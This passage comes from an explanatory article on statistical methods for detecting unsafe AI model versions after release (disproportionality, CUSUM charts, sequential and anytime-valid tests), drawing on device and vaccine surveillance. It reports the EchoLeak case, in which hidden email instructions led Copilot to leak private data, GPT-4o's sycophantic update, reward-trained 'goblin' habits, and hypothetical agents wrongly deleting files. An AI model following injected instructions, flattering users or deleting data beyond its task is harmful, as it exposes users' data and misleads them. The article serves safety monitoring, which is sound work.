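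Babic and colleagues did not calculate disproportionality, but their table gives the counts needed to do so. Injuries make up 42 of the glucose monitor's 275 reports, or 15.3%, and 42 of the 668 reports on everything else, or 6.3%. The PRR is 2.4, which meets the usual thresholds. But nearly half of those 668 reports concern the microbe-identifying machine, which works on laboratory samples and had only three reported injuries. Without it, the PRR falls to 1.4 and the chi-squared statistic to 2.3, so the glucose monitor no longer meets the thresholds. A product can clearly meet them just because it is compared with products that do different things.

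Babic and colleagues conclude that the reporting system is inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices. Without usage figures, the number of reports can't show which device is safer, and the companies with the most reports may be the most diligent about reporting. Some faults also appear only across many patients. If a device estimates an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients and only 30 have it, the estimates are badly wrong overall, but no single one is clearly a malfunction. The researchers recommend that manufacturers report significant changes in training data and conditions of use every quarter, and suggest labels that describe the people on whom a device was tested.

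### Testing individual reports as they arrive

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, take a different approach, designed to detect discrimination. Their test compares a group's share of reports with its share of everyone who uses a system. It flags the group if

share of reports > β × share of population

where β (beta) is the amount of over-representation that the analyst will tolerate. The test updates with each report and limits the chance of ever raising a false flag, however often the analyst checks.

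One form of the test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the next report will come from the group. The odds are set so that the gambler can expect to gain only if the group's share of reports exceeds the limit. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and β is 2, so the limit is 20%. With the largest stake allowed, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. With ten groups and a 10% chance of a false flag, the test flags the group when the money reaches 10 / 0.1 = 100 units. If 40% of reports came from this group, reaching 100 units would take about 45 reports. This example keeps the stake fixed, but the actual test adjusts it as reports come in.

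A large share of reports implies a high risk only if the group doesn't report much more readily than others. Dai and colleagues express this as a limit, *b*, on how far the group's ratio of reports to real incidents exceeds the average ratio. Then

group's risk / average risk ≥ β / *b*

If *b* is 1.25 and the test establishes over-representation by a factor of 1.75, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The analyst can't determine *b* from the data, so has to assume it or estimate it from other evidence.

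Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, testing 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were most affected. The researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight, and they estimated each group's share of vaccinations by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

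Their other example used real mortgage refusals at three large US lenders but simulated the complaints, using three patterns of reporting across 115 groups. With β at 1.6, the betting test needed an average of about 1,700 to 4,200 reports, and the first group it flagged typically had 1.7 to 1.8 times the average risk of an unjustified refusal. When applicants with weaker finances were more likely to complain, the first group flagged by a faster test had an average risk ratio of only 1.05. In that simulation, one group's ratio of reports to real incidents was 2.7 times the average, so a β of 1.6 gave no guarantee.

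### From groups of people to model versions

The same mathematics applies to model versions. Version D has 7.2% of the invented company's sessions and 12.9% of its confirmed incidents, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.8. The earlier binomial calculation for D was a one-off form of this comparison. Usage can't be wholly unknown, because the analyst needs each version's share of sessions, though not the number of sessions.

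The assumption about reporting is harder to defend for versions. A new release attracts attention, and its interface may make it easier to complain. If users reported D's incidents 1.25 times as readily as average, the estimated risk ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.4. If they reported them 1.8 times as readily, it would fall to 1, meaning no excess risk. A company could estimate *b* by checking a random sample of sessions for incidents that nobody reported, though the sample would have to be very large if incidents were rare.

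Shares of use also change much faster than the make-up of a population. After the release of a new default version, a test that still used last month's shares would flag that version merely because its use had grown, so the analyst would have to update the shares daily. Daily updates are possible in principle, since Dai and colleagues note that their method doesn't strictly require every report to come from the same fixed distribution. But a company with daily figures for each version can usually calculate incident rates directly. The method would be more useful to a regulator or researcher if companies disclosed shares of use but not totals.

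### Public AI incident databases

No published study appears to have applied disproportionality analysis to a public AI incident database by model or developer. The available figures are only incident counts. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10% of incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers, but the developer is unknown in almost half of all reported incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted incidents in the AI Incident Database by the company that deployed the system, and found 39 for Tesla, 36 for Facebook and 28 for Google. It warns that the biases of those who submit and review incidents may affect the data.

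A PRR calculated from such counts would mostly reflect what each company sells. Tesla's incidents, for example, would be disproportionately about driving. Tan and colleagues call combinations that can't occur, such as an injection-site reaction to a pill, "structural zeros", and a database that mixes cars with chatbots has many of them. Limiting the comparison to coding agents would help but would leave few incidents.

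The records also lack the necessary detail. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the database's main fields, which include the alleged developer and deployer but not the model version. Sidhu and colleagues found that the database hosts several schemes for classifying incidents, but none has been applied to every entry. Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude such catalogues from their method because the catalogues focus on one-off, large-scale events, while the method needs many individual reports about one system.

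Public reporting schemes of that kind are not yet in mainstream use for AI, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Social media sometimes fills the gap. In April 2025, users posted so many examples of GPT-4o's excessive flattery that OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Reddit posts about people developing delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT had prompted no comparable response. The paper suggests this was partly because the delusions were a more complex problem. Another possible reason is that likes and reposts on Twitter (now X) showed how many users had noticed the flattery, whereas the Reddit posts came across as individual stories. Posts about the flattery could also spread easily because it seemed to affect everyone and was easy to show in a funny or alarming way. Posts about faults that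 affect only a few users are much less likely to spread.

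## Watching a version's rate over time

A company with figures for both incidents and use can check every version each week, or even each day, instead of once a quarter. Frequent checks can reveal a bad version sooner, but they also give chance more opportunities to cause a false alarm. If an ordinary version has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each weekly test, its chance of at least one in a year is

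1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

This assumes that each test uses only that week's incidents. If the company tests the running total every week, the tests share data and the chance is lower, but still several times 5%. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, call this "peeking". They found that developers at Netflix did it with tests that are valid only if run once.

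A stricter weekly test reduces false alarms but misses too many real increases. Suppose a hypothetical coding agent runs 200,000 sessions a day and normally makes 5 wrongful deletions per million sessions, or one a day. With a Bonferroni correction for 52 weekly tests, the company would raise an alarm only at 17 or more deletions in a week, when seven are normal. An agent with double the normal rate would reach 17 in only 24% of weeks. The weekly test would also ignore evidence from earlier weeks, even one with 16 deletions, whereas sequential methods accumulate evidence over time.

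### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, comes from factory inspection, where E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The company first chooses the increase it wants to detect, as a ratio *R* to the normal rate. Each day it updates a running sum:

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + *O* × ln *R* − (*R* − 1) × μ)

Here *O* is the day's incident count, μ is the expected count and ln is the natural logarithm. The amount added each day is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the count is at *R* times the normal rate with how probable it is at the normal rate. To detect a doubling from one incident a day, the daily step is 0.693 × *O* − 1. Six days might look like this:

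| Day | Incidents | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.39 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 3 | +1.08 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.39 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 4 | +1.77 | 3.62 |

With an illustrative limit of 3.5, the chart gives an alarm on day six. The counts from days three to six are together about 37 times as probable at double the normal rate as at the normal rate. Day six's four incidents would be weak evidence alone, since a version with the normal rate has four or more on about 2% of days, or seven days a year.

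At the normal rate, the steps average −0.31, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At double that rate, they average +0.39, and the sum climbs. The sum cannot fall below zero, which prevents a long period with few incidents from lowering it so far that it would mask a later increase in the rate.

### Choosing the limit

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. For the chart above, the averages are approximately:

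| Limit | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 87 days | 6 days |
| 3.5 | 260 days | 9 days |
| 5.0 | 1,200 days | 13 days |

Raising the limit from 3.5 to 5 makes false alarms almost five times rarer and adds only about four days to the delay. But a company tracking ten kinds of incident for each of six versions would have 60 charts like this one, and with a limit of 3.5 they would together give a false alarm about every four days. To reduce that to one a year, the company would need a limit of about 7.9, and detecting a doubling would then take around 20 days.

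Companies usually set the limit by simulation. A program draws random daily counts at the normal rate, runs the chart until it crosses a trial limit, and records how long that took. The average over thousands of runs estimates the expected time between false alarms. The analyst adjusts the limit until that time is acceptable, then simulates a doubled rate to find how long the chart takes to detect it.

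The simulated counts have to vary as much as real ones. If deletions always came in pairs, a chart with a limit of 3.5 would give a false alarm about every 47 days instead of every 260. The company can allow for this by drawing whole days at random from its own records. Williams and colleagues found large ordinary variation between weeks for ChatGPT, so limits that allow only for chance would probably cause too many alarms.

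The normal rate is an estimate, and *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* warns against treating it as exact. If the agent's true normal rate were 1.2 incidents a day and the company believed it was 1, false alarms would be about three times as frequent. In their study of UK hip implants, Begun and colleagues allowed for this by simulating errors in the estimated normal rate as well as in the counts. They chose limits that should, with 90% confidence, keep the chance of any false alarm between 2005 and 2012 to about 10%.

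### Sequential probability ratio tests

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) suits a choice between two possibilities, such as whether a new version has the normal rate or double the normal rate. Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s. It adds up the same steps as the CUSUM, but without the floor:

*L* = *O* × ln *R* − (*R* − 1) × μ

*O* and μ are now totals since the version's release. The company flags the version if *L* rises above ln[(1 − β) / α] and clears it if *L* falls below ln[β / (1 − α)]. α is roughly the chance of flagging an ordinary version, and β is roughly the chance of clearing one with *R* times the normal rate. If α is 5% and β is 10%, the limits are 2.89 and −2.25.

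Version D had 19 incidents when 10 were expected, which gives an *L* of 3.17, enough for a flag. Version A's *L* is −18.4, so the company would have cleared it long before it reached 12 million sessions. Versions E and F have *L* values of 0.97 and −0.5, so the test would continue for both.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* (Matheny, Normand and colleagues, 2011) applied a version of this test to deaths after 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. The test adjusted for each patient's risk, used the same α and β, and was set to detect a doubling of the odds of death. It restarted each year, flagged all five cases in which the state had classified a hospital as an outlier, and gave one false alarm. The paper reports that the test correctly left 79 of 80 other results unflagged, but the paper's total of 83 yearly results leaves only 78 besides those five.

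The test could have warned hospitals well before the state's public reports. One hospital's first outlier result became public at least two years after the operations. But the study used past data, and the risk model was unstable in its first two months.

An SPRT for a doubling may overlook a smaller increase. The maximised form, maxSPRT, replaces *R* with whatever ratio best fits the data so far. When *O* is greater than μ,

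*L* = *O* × ln(*O* / μ) − (*O* − μ)

and otherwise *L* is zero. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, analysts calculate the limit before they start, from α, the number of checks and the amount of data they expect at each. *Sequential-package*, the manual for a free statistics program, describes functions for these calculations. With continuous checks at the 5% level until the expected count reaches 10, the limit is about 3.47. D's final *L* is 3.20, so it would need a 20th incident to cross the limit at that point.

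Continuous checks can also flag a version after a single incident. With a limit of 3.47, one deletion within roughly the first 2,300 sessions would be enough. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, studied this problem in US vaccine monitoring, where analysts test new data weekly. They found that requiring a minimum number of events can increase power and shorten the average time to a signal for the same α. Early flags use up part of the permitted false-alarm probability, so ruling them out allows a lower limit later. In separate work, Silva and Kulldorff advise getting data as often as possible and testing whenever new data arrive.

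### Anytime-valid tests

A maxSPRT needs a planned end, but a company may not know how long a version will stay in service. Anytime-valid tests, such as the betting test for discrimination in the previous section, don't need a planned end. A simple version for incident counts starts with one imaginary unit of money and calculates

*M* = *R*^*O* × e^(−(*R* − 1)μ)

With *R* = 2, each incident doubles the money, and each expected incident divides it by e, or about 2.72. At the normal rate, the gambler cannot expect to profit, so by Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is at most α. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same rule for audits in which the auditor chooses each test after seeing earlier results.

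For α = 5%, the company would flag a version when *M* reaches 20. With *R* = 2, D's *M* is 2^19 × e^(−10), or about 24, so the company would flag D. But it must choose *R* before it sees the counts, and D's *M* would have been only 15 with *R* = 1.5 and 2.4 with *R* = 3. If the company had planned to use the average of *M* over these three values of *R*, the result would have been about 14, not enough for a flag.

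| Method | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | A version in long service may get worse at any time | It gives a false alarm eventually |
| SPRT | A new version may have a rate a given number of times the normal one | It responds slowly to a change after a long good record |
| maxSPRT | The size of a new version's possible increase is unknown | It needs a planned end |
| Anytime-valid | The company wants to check and stop freely | It usually needs more data than a test with a fixed end |

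A long good record can greatly delay detection by the SPRT and the simple betting test. After 100 ordinary days with one incident expected on each, the logarithm of *M* would average about −31. If the rate then doubled, *M* would take about 87 days to reach 20 units. The CUSUM with a limit of 3.5 would take about nine days to raise an alarm, though its chance of a false alarm keeps growing the longer it runs.

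### Staged release

Software companies often run canary tests, in which they first give a new version to a small, random share of users and compare it with the old one. Lindon and colleagues describe two at Netflix that used anytime-valid tests with a 1% chance of a false alarm. One detected a delay in starting videos in about 65 seconds, and the other detected a bug that stopped some devices from playing videos at all in 11 seconds. According to Lindon and colleagues, Netflix's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

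Netflix records successful starts so often that a drop shows up within seconds. Wrongful deletions are much rarer. Detecting a doubling from 5 per million with the simple betting test would take about 1.7 million sessions on average. If the company had a million sessions a day in total, the time needed would depend on the new version's share:

| Share of sessions | Sessions a day | Average time to detect a doubling |
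|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 168 days |
| 5% | 50,000 | 34 days |
| 20% | 200,000 | 8 days |
| 100% | 1 million | Less than 2 days |

A small first stage therefore does little to reveal a doubled rate or to reduce the number of deletions before detection, which would be about 17 in every row of the table. It is more useful against much worse faults. At ten times the normal rate, the agent would usually reach the limit within about 100,000 sessions, or ten days at a 1% share. If the company started at 100%, that many sessions would take under three hours, and would probably be over before anyone had reviewed the first deletion.

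The company can use the test as a halting rule, stopping the release if the fifth deletion comes within the first 94,000 sessions, the tenth within 787,000 or the twentieth within 2.2 million. It would decide separately whether to withdraw or repair a halted version. It could use the SPRT's lower limit to decide when to expand the release. A version with no deletions in its first 450,000 sessions would pass, but each deletion would add about 139,000 sessions to the requirement.

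These rules assume that the normal rate is known and steady. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) offers a method for canary tests that needs neither assumption, because it uses only which version each incident came from. Suppose the new version has 20% of sessions. If the versions have equal rates, each incident has a 20% chance of coming from the new one. If the new version has double the rate, that chance is 33%. The gambler then multiplies the money by 1.67 for an incident from the new version and by 0.83 for one from the old version.

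As in any randomised comparison, a change in customers affects both versions. But detection takes longer, because chance also affects the old version's count. Detecting a doubling of the rate would take a little over 2 million sessions with the new version, instead of the 1.7 million needed without the comparison.

### Updates, slow drift and short-lived versions

When a company updates a version, it has to decide whether to reset the sum to zero and whether to change the normal rate. Resetting the sum keeps the old version's incidents from counting against the new one. But if the company starts a new anytime-valid test at the 5% level for each of 12 releases a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year could be as high as 46%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the company could divide that 5% among the releases, which would raise the threshold for a flag from 20 to 240. Detecting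 a doubling of the incident rate would then take about 3 million sessions instead of 1.7 million.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) deals with a related problem in systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It tests, over the whole deployment, the single claim that every configuration keeps its error rate within its own allowance. Operators can therefore change the system without losing the guarantee on the false-alarm rate, which earlier methods provided only for one fixed model.

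Changing the normal rate after every update can hide slow drift. If each of five releases has an incident rate 15% higher than the one before, the fifth has about double the original rate, but comparing it with the fourth shows only a 15% increase. A company can keep a second chart for the whole model family, with a fixed normal rate from a period it considered acceptable. It should change that rate only for a stated reason, such as a new definition of an incident.

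Gradual changes in how incidents are recorded can also make these charts misleading. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of sequential testing in a US vaccine-monitoring programme. Earlier studies had found that an older whooping-cough vaccine caused more seizures than its replacement, but in this trial the replacement seemed worse. Recorded seizures had been rising over the years, probably because the clinics had become better at collecting data. A company that improves its logs while it releases new versions could similarly mistake better recording for a higher incident rate in the newer versions.

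Late reports make the latest period look too safe. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used a monthly maxSPRT and reduced each month's expected count to the share of cases that should have reached the database by then. Reviewers may also dismiss incidents that the company has already counted. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* shows that adding missed real events later does not increase the chance of a false alarm, so its correction deals with counted events that turn out not to be real.

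Some versions are retired before there is enough data to tell whether their incident rate is abnormal. A version that handles 20,000 sessions a day for 30 days would have only 3 expected incidents at the normal rate. If its true rate were double that, the simple betting test would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging it. To get more data, the company can also count near misses, or combine several short-lived versions that share the same weights or tools. It should also keep the unfinished result on record, because the version's successor may have inherited any fault it had.

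### The Mynx vascular-closure device

The Mynx device seals the artery in the groin after a doctor has used it to reach the heart. Earlier evidence had linked the device to bleeding and other complications. In *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (2017), Resnic, Majithia and colleagues used a US registry to monitor 73,124 patients who received a Mynx device between January 2011 and September 2013, and compared them with similar patients who received other closure devices.

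The first alerts came within 12 months. Over the whole study, 1.2% of Mynx patients had a vascular complication, compared with 0.8% of the other patients, a relative risk of 1.59 (95% interval 1.42 to 1.78). Resnic and colleagues confirmed every alert in 48,992 later patients, so the alerts are unlikely to be due to chance.

The device may not account for the whole difference. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017) reports comments from two cardiologists who were not among the authors. They suggested that doctors might have chosen Mynx for arteries that were harder to close, and noted that such devices take time to learn. Matching could account only for differences that the registry recorded.

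In *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, Majithia, Matheny and colleagues later examined how much sooner an alert could have come. They added earlier patients, for a total of 109,857, and replayed the data quarter by quarter from July 2009. Each quarter, the system matched the patients again and tested the accumulated results. They accounted for the repeated tests with an O'Brien–Fleming correction, which requires very strong evidence at early checks and less at later ones.

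The alert came in the third quarter of 2010, after 15 months of data and a year earlier than in the first study. Doctors used 24,949 Mynx devices in the year between the two alerts. Majithia and colleagues estimate that a recall after the earlier alert might have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications. That seems too high, because the difference in risk of 0.47 percentage points would mean only about 516 extra complications among all 109,857 patients, and about 117 in that year alone. The estimate may include complications that patients would also have had with another device.

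### Hip implants in the UK

Begun and colleagues tested their CUSUM on two metal hip cups that the National Joint Registry had already identified as outliers. They updated the sums every quarter from 2005 to 2012 and adjusted them for patients' characteristics. They ran charts for failure rates 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 times the normal rate, and some of the charts also allowed for differences between hospitals.

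| Cup | CUSUM alarm | Registry's finding | Last implanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DePuy ASR | Third or fourth quarter of 2009 | April 2010 | July 2010 |
| Biomet M2A-38 | Between the second quarters of 2010 and 2011 | 2014 | June 2011 |

The CUSUM flagged the Biomet cup about three to four years before the registry did. But surgeons stopped using that cup in June 2011, so the earlier alarm would have spared few new patients, and none if it had come only three years before the registry's. It might still have led to closer follow-up of people who already had the implant.

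Begun, MacGregor and colleagues (2020) tested a harder case, with 236 types of hip cup, in *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates*. Each quarter, they recalculated the normal rate from the most popular implants and removed any cup that had already triggered an alarm. They controlled the false discovery rate within each quarter at a level meant to give one false alarm every 40 years on average.

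Three cups triggered repeated alarms for a year or more, including the DePuy cup, which the method again flagged in late 2009 or early 2010. But the Biomet cup now triggered its first alarm in the second quarter of 2012, and triggered none when the model adjusted for differences between hospitals, so the method's lead over the registry had shrunk to about two years or disappeared. This is probably partly because screening many products requires stricter limits, but the method for calculating the normal rate had also changed.

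Four cups, each used in fewer than 60 patients, gave one alarm apiece. The researchers suspect that only repeated alarms for widely used implants are a real concern, though they recommend a clinical review of every alarm. An AI company could likewise prioritize versions whose alarms persist as new sessions arrive, unless the harm is so severe that waiting would be dangerous.

### Monitoring deployed AI models

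*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as the same trade-off between false alarms and delay. The largest real-world example is the earlier study of 189 model endpoints. Every hour, Chauvin and colleagues compared each endpoint's latest 24 hourly responses with the previous 24. They made roughly 375,000 comparisons over a combined 43 years of tracking, so even a test with a one-in-a-thousand false-alarm rate would have given hundreds of false alarms. They therefore reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They set this limit without a list of known changes, so the number of changes it missed is unknown. They suggest trying a CUSUM instead.

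*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two betting tests to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. One test uses only the model's inputs, and the other also measures how well its predictions match the outcomes. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts treating more young adults, for whom the model already predicts well, the method adjusts without raising an alarm. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the predictions fail even though the patients look the same, and the second test raises an alarm.

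Prinster and colleagues report better results than existing methods on real data sets, but their method requires data on the true outcomes. A hospital eventually learns who had sepsis, but an AI company may never learn which of its agent's sessions ended in an unreported deletion.

Medical researchers have also used the CUSUM to monitor AI. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes its use on two collections of audio recordings for detecting COVID-19. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used it to track the share of cancers that a model found. The chart quickly detected a lasting drop, which the researchers had simulated by changing the mix of patients. The test shows that the chart works when a change is clear, but it doesn't measure how often such changes happen in hospitals.

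For AI agents, *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes an anytime-valid alarm that a company can check after each tool call or after a batch of completed runs. The company could use the alarm to stop an agent or refer its work to a person before the agent gives a risky final answer. The alarm's guarantee depends on a measure of risk at each step, which is harder to obtain than a count of confirmed incidents.

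A simpler method is to have a language model read the daily figures and report any change. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested this with GLM-5.2 on deployments of programs that other AI models had written to adjust a service's computing capacity. GLM-5.2 received hourly summaries from ten normal days and from each day of the deployment so far. In the 46 deployments of Codex's programs that eventually failed, it reported a change too early 57% of the time. For programs by three other models, the rate was 71% to 100%. The test ran GLM-5.2 without extended reasoning, so a stronger setup might do better. But unlike a CUSUM, a language model's daily judgments have no limit that the company can adjust to get a known rate of false alarms.

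## Investigating a flagged version

When a comparison or running chart flags a version, it makes sense to look for data errors first, because correcting them changes the figures used in every later check. It makes sense to check for a fault in the model last, because that takes longest to establish and most of the other causes can look like one. If the harm is severe, the company should restrict the version immediately and investigate afterwards.

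| Possible explanation, in order | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| Wrong identifier | The exact version and configuration that the server logged for each incident |
| Duplicates | Session identifiers and the times of the deletions |
| A change in detection or publicity | Rates based only on sources that worked the same way for every version |
| Wrong exposure | Session totals from a second record, such as bills or a cloud host's counts |
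| Different use mix | Comparisons within groups of similar sessions |
| One customer or tool | Rates recalculated without that customer, or separately for each tool version |
| A fault in the model | Repeated runs of the same inputs on this version and others |

Version D had 19 wrongful deletions and an upper 95% limit of 17, so it would no longer be outside the limit if just two of the 19 were duplicates or belonged to another version. But investigators have to check the other versions' incidents just as carefully. If a tenth of every version's incidents were duplicates, removing only D's would lower its incident ratio from 1.9 to 1.7, whereas removing all of them would leave it at 1.9.

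An identifier can also be correct but too broad. Hoogervorst and colleagues describe this problem in knee implants, where one brand name may cover cemented and uncemented versions, or fixed and rotating ones. The NexGen system performed well overall, but some combinations that included one of its variants failed significantly more often.

Investigators can test for publicity by comparing when incidents were reported with when they happened. A news story tends to produce a burst of reports about deletions that happened weeks apart, while a new fault produces deletions that begin around the same time.

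### One customer or configuration behind most cases

Suppose again that eight of D's 19 deletions came from one customer's faulty script, and that this customer had 100,000 of D's 2 million sessions. Without that customer, D has 11 deletions against an expected 9.5, and an ordinary version would have at least that many about 35% of the time. Any version looks better without its worst customer, so investigators should remove the worst customer from the other versions too. They should also check whether the same script causes deletions with another version. If it doesn't, the customer may have been the first to run into a weakness in D.

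OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. When its use grew with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that responses with the "Nerdy" personality setting made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of the word. Those responses had about 78 times as many mentions each, on average, as the rest. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

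The setting was only part of the explanation. During training, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures when the model used this personality, and the metaphors had spread to responses without it. OpenAI reduced the mentions by retiring the setting in March 2026, but they rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the setting. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Incidents that cluster in one configuration may therefore come from the model's training.

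### Australia's three-stage review

Australia's joint registry flags and assesses implants in three stages, according to Zhou and colleagues. First, a program flags implants whose failure rates exceed the registry's thresholds. Clinical directors, statisticians and data managers then investigate, adjust for other factors that might explain the difference, and calculate a hazard ratio, which compares failure rates among patients who have had their implants for the same length of time. If the difference is still significant, an independent panel of orthopaedic surgeons decides whether to name the implant in the annual report. Representatives of the regulator may take part.

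The investigation of version D would probably not go past the second stage, because adjusting for its unattended sessions lowers its incident ratio to 1.19, which chance could easily explain.

An AI company could run the first two stages with its own staff. The third would need a panel of outsiders who could read the relevant sessions and challenge the adjustments, including engineers who know how agents fail and people who know the customers' work. The panel would also need the power to publish its findings, because otherwise the company could ignore them.

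The registry has other advantages that would be harder to copy. It records more than 99% of the country's joint replacements and checks hospitals' forms against health department records. Since 2009, a levy on the industry has helped pay for it. Manufacturers and regulators can see updated figures every day through secure portals, without waiting for the panel. An AI registry could similarly send early flags to developers privately and name versions publicly only after a review.

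### How often registry flags and safety notices agree

Comparing flags with another source of warnings gives some idea of how many faults each source misses. Of the 47 knee implants that Hoogervorst and colleagues compared, just over half had both a registry flag and an official safety notice. This overlap does not measure accuracy, because neither list shows which implants were faulty.

Failure rates suggest that many of the 12 implants with only a notice were not missed outliers. Their median failure risk was 3.8% over ten years, compared with 8.2% for those on both lists. The most common subject of notices in both groups was manufacturing, packaging or shipping. Mechanical and compatibility problems made up about 14% of notices for implants on both lists, but none of the notices for the other 12.

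The agreement between the lists may also be weaker than it looks, because Hoogervorst and colleagues matched them by brand name. For 14 of the 26 implants on both lists, a notice concerned the cemented version when the registry had flagged a different version of the implant.

In *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources*, Ren, Hoogervorst and colleagues (2025) examined 30 randomly chosen hip and knee implants and found warnings about 21. Registries had flagged 18, some only in combination with another part. Scientific papers raised concerns about eight, and official notices covered seven. The counts imply that only six of the 18 implants flagged by registries also had an official notice.

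Two sources that warn about the same product may be describing different problems. Registries flagged one hip cup only when surgeons paired it with a particular stem, but its safety notice was about packaging that was hard to open. By contrast, registries, scientific papers and a notice about a defective component all pointed to higher risks with the Vanguard CR knee, probably for the same reason.

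Neither study found that one source consistently gave earlier warnings. A registry first flagged a Vanguard knee in 2009, seven years before the brand's first notice, whereas the Attune knee had its first notice in 2015, eight years before its first registry flag. An AI company that only counts incidents, or only investigates individual complaints, should therefore expect to miss faults that the other method would find.

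Registry figures also cannot establish why an implant fails. The Australian registry flagged early failures of the Continuum hip cup, and a Finnish registry study confirmed them. A clinical study was needed to trace the problem to a liner that covered too little of the joint, which made the hip dislocate more often.

### Finding the cause of an agent's failure

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to investigate individual incidents, based on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. They divide causes into three groups. Applied to a wrongful deletion, these might be:

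| Group | Possible cause | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors, such as training, standing instructions and the code that connects a model to its tools | A new instruction to free up disk space | The instructions and a log of recent changes |
| Contextual factors, such as the task, tools and information in that session | A file tool that lists a live database as temporary | The tool's version and its exact response |
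| Cognitive errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | A plan that ignores a warning in the project folder | The agent's written reasoning and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in what the agent did, without assuming that agents think as people do. The groups form a causal chain, so one deletion can have a cause in each. Each cause suggests a different remedy, so the company could reword the instruction, repair the file tool, or require approval before the agent deletes anything in a folder with a warning.

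The agent's written reasoning is often the most revealing record, but it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Investigators should use it to form hypotheses, then test them in other ways.

Ezell and colleagues apply their method to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data without any action by the user, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. Public information shows that Copilot's filters failed, but not why. Copilot may have treated the hidden instructions as the user's, or its reasoning may have labeled them malicious before it followed them anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to determine the cause. Judging whether the fix was adequate would also require a record of what Microsoft changed.

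### Replaying the same inputs

The most direct test of a model is to rerun the same session on several versions. The investigator needs the complete inputs, the same settings, and the files and tools as they were before the incident. Because a model's responses vary between runs, each session needs many runs.

Suppose the company restores the files from ten of D's incidents in a sealed test environment and reruns each session five times on version D and five times on version A. D deletes the wrong files in 12 of 50 runs, and A in 3 of 50. If the two versions were equally likely to fail in these sessions, D would do at least this much worse only about 1% of the time.

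The company can then change one part at a time. If D runs with A's instructions and deletes no more than A does, the problem involves D's instructions. If D still deletes more than A with the same instructions, tools and settings, the cause is probably in the weights.

This comparison is biased against D because the company chose sessions in which D had already failed. Version A might do badly in a different set, so the company should also replay A's incidents on both versions, along with some sessions in which neither version failed.

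OpenAI used a related comparison to explain the goblin references. It took pairs of training outputs for the same task, one with a creature word and one without, and checked how each reward signal scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the data sets.

### Three faulty releases

Developers' accounts of their own failures show how such investigations go in practice. A 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering and led it to endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

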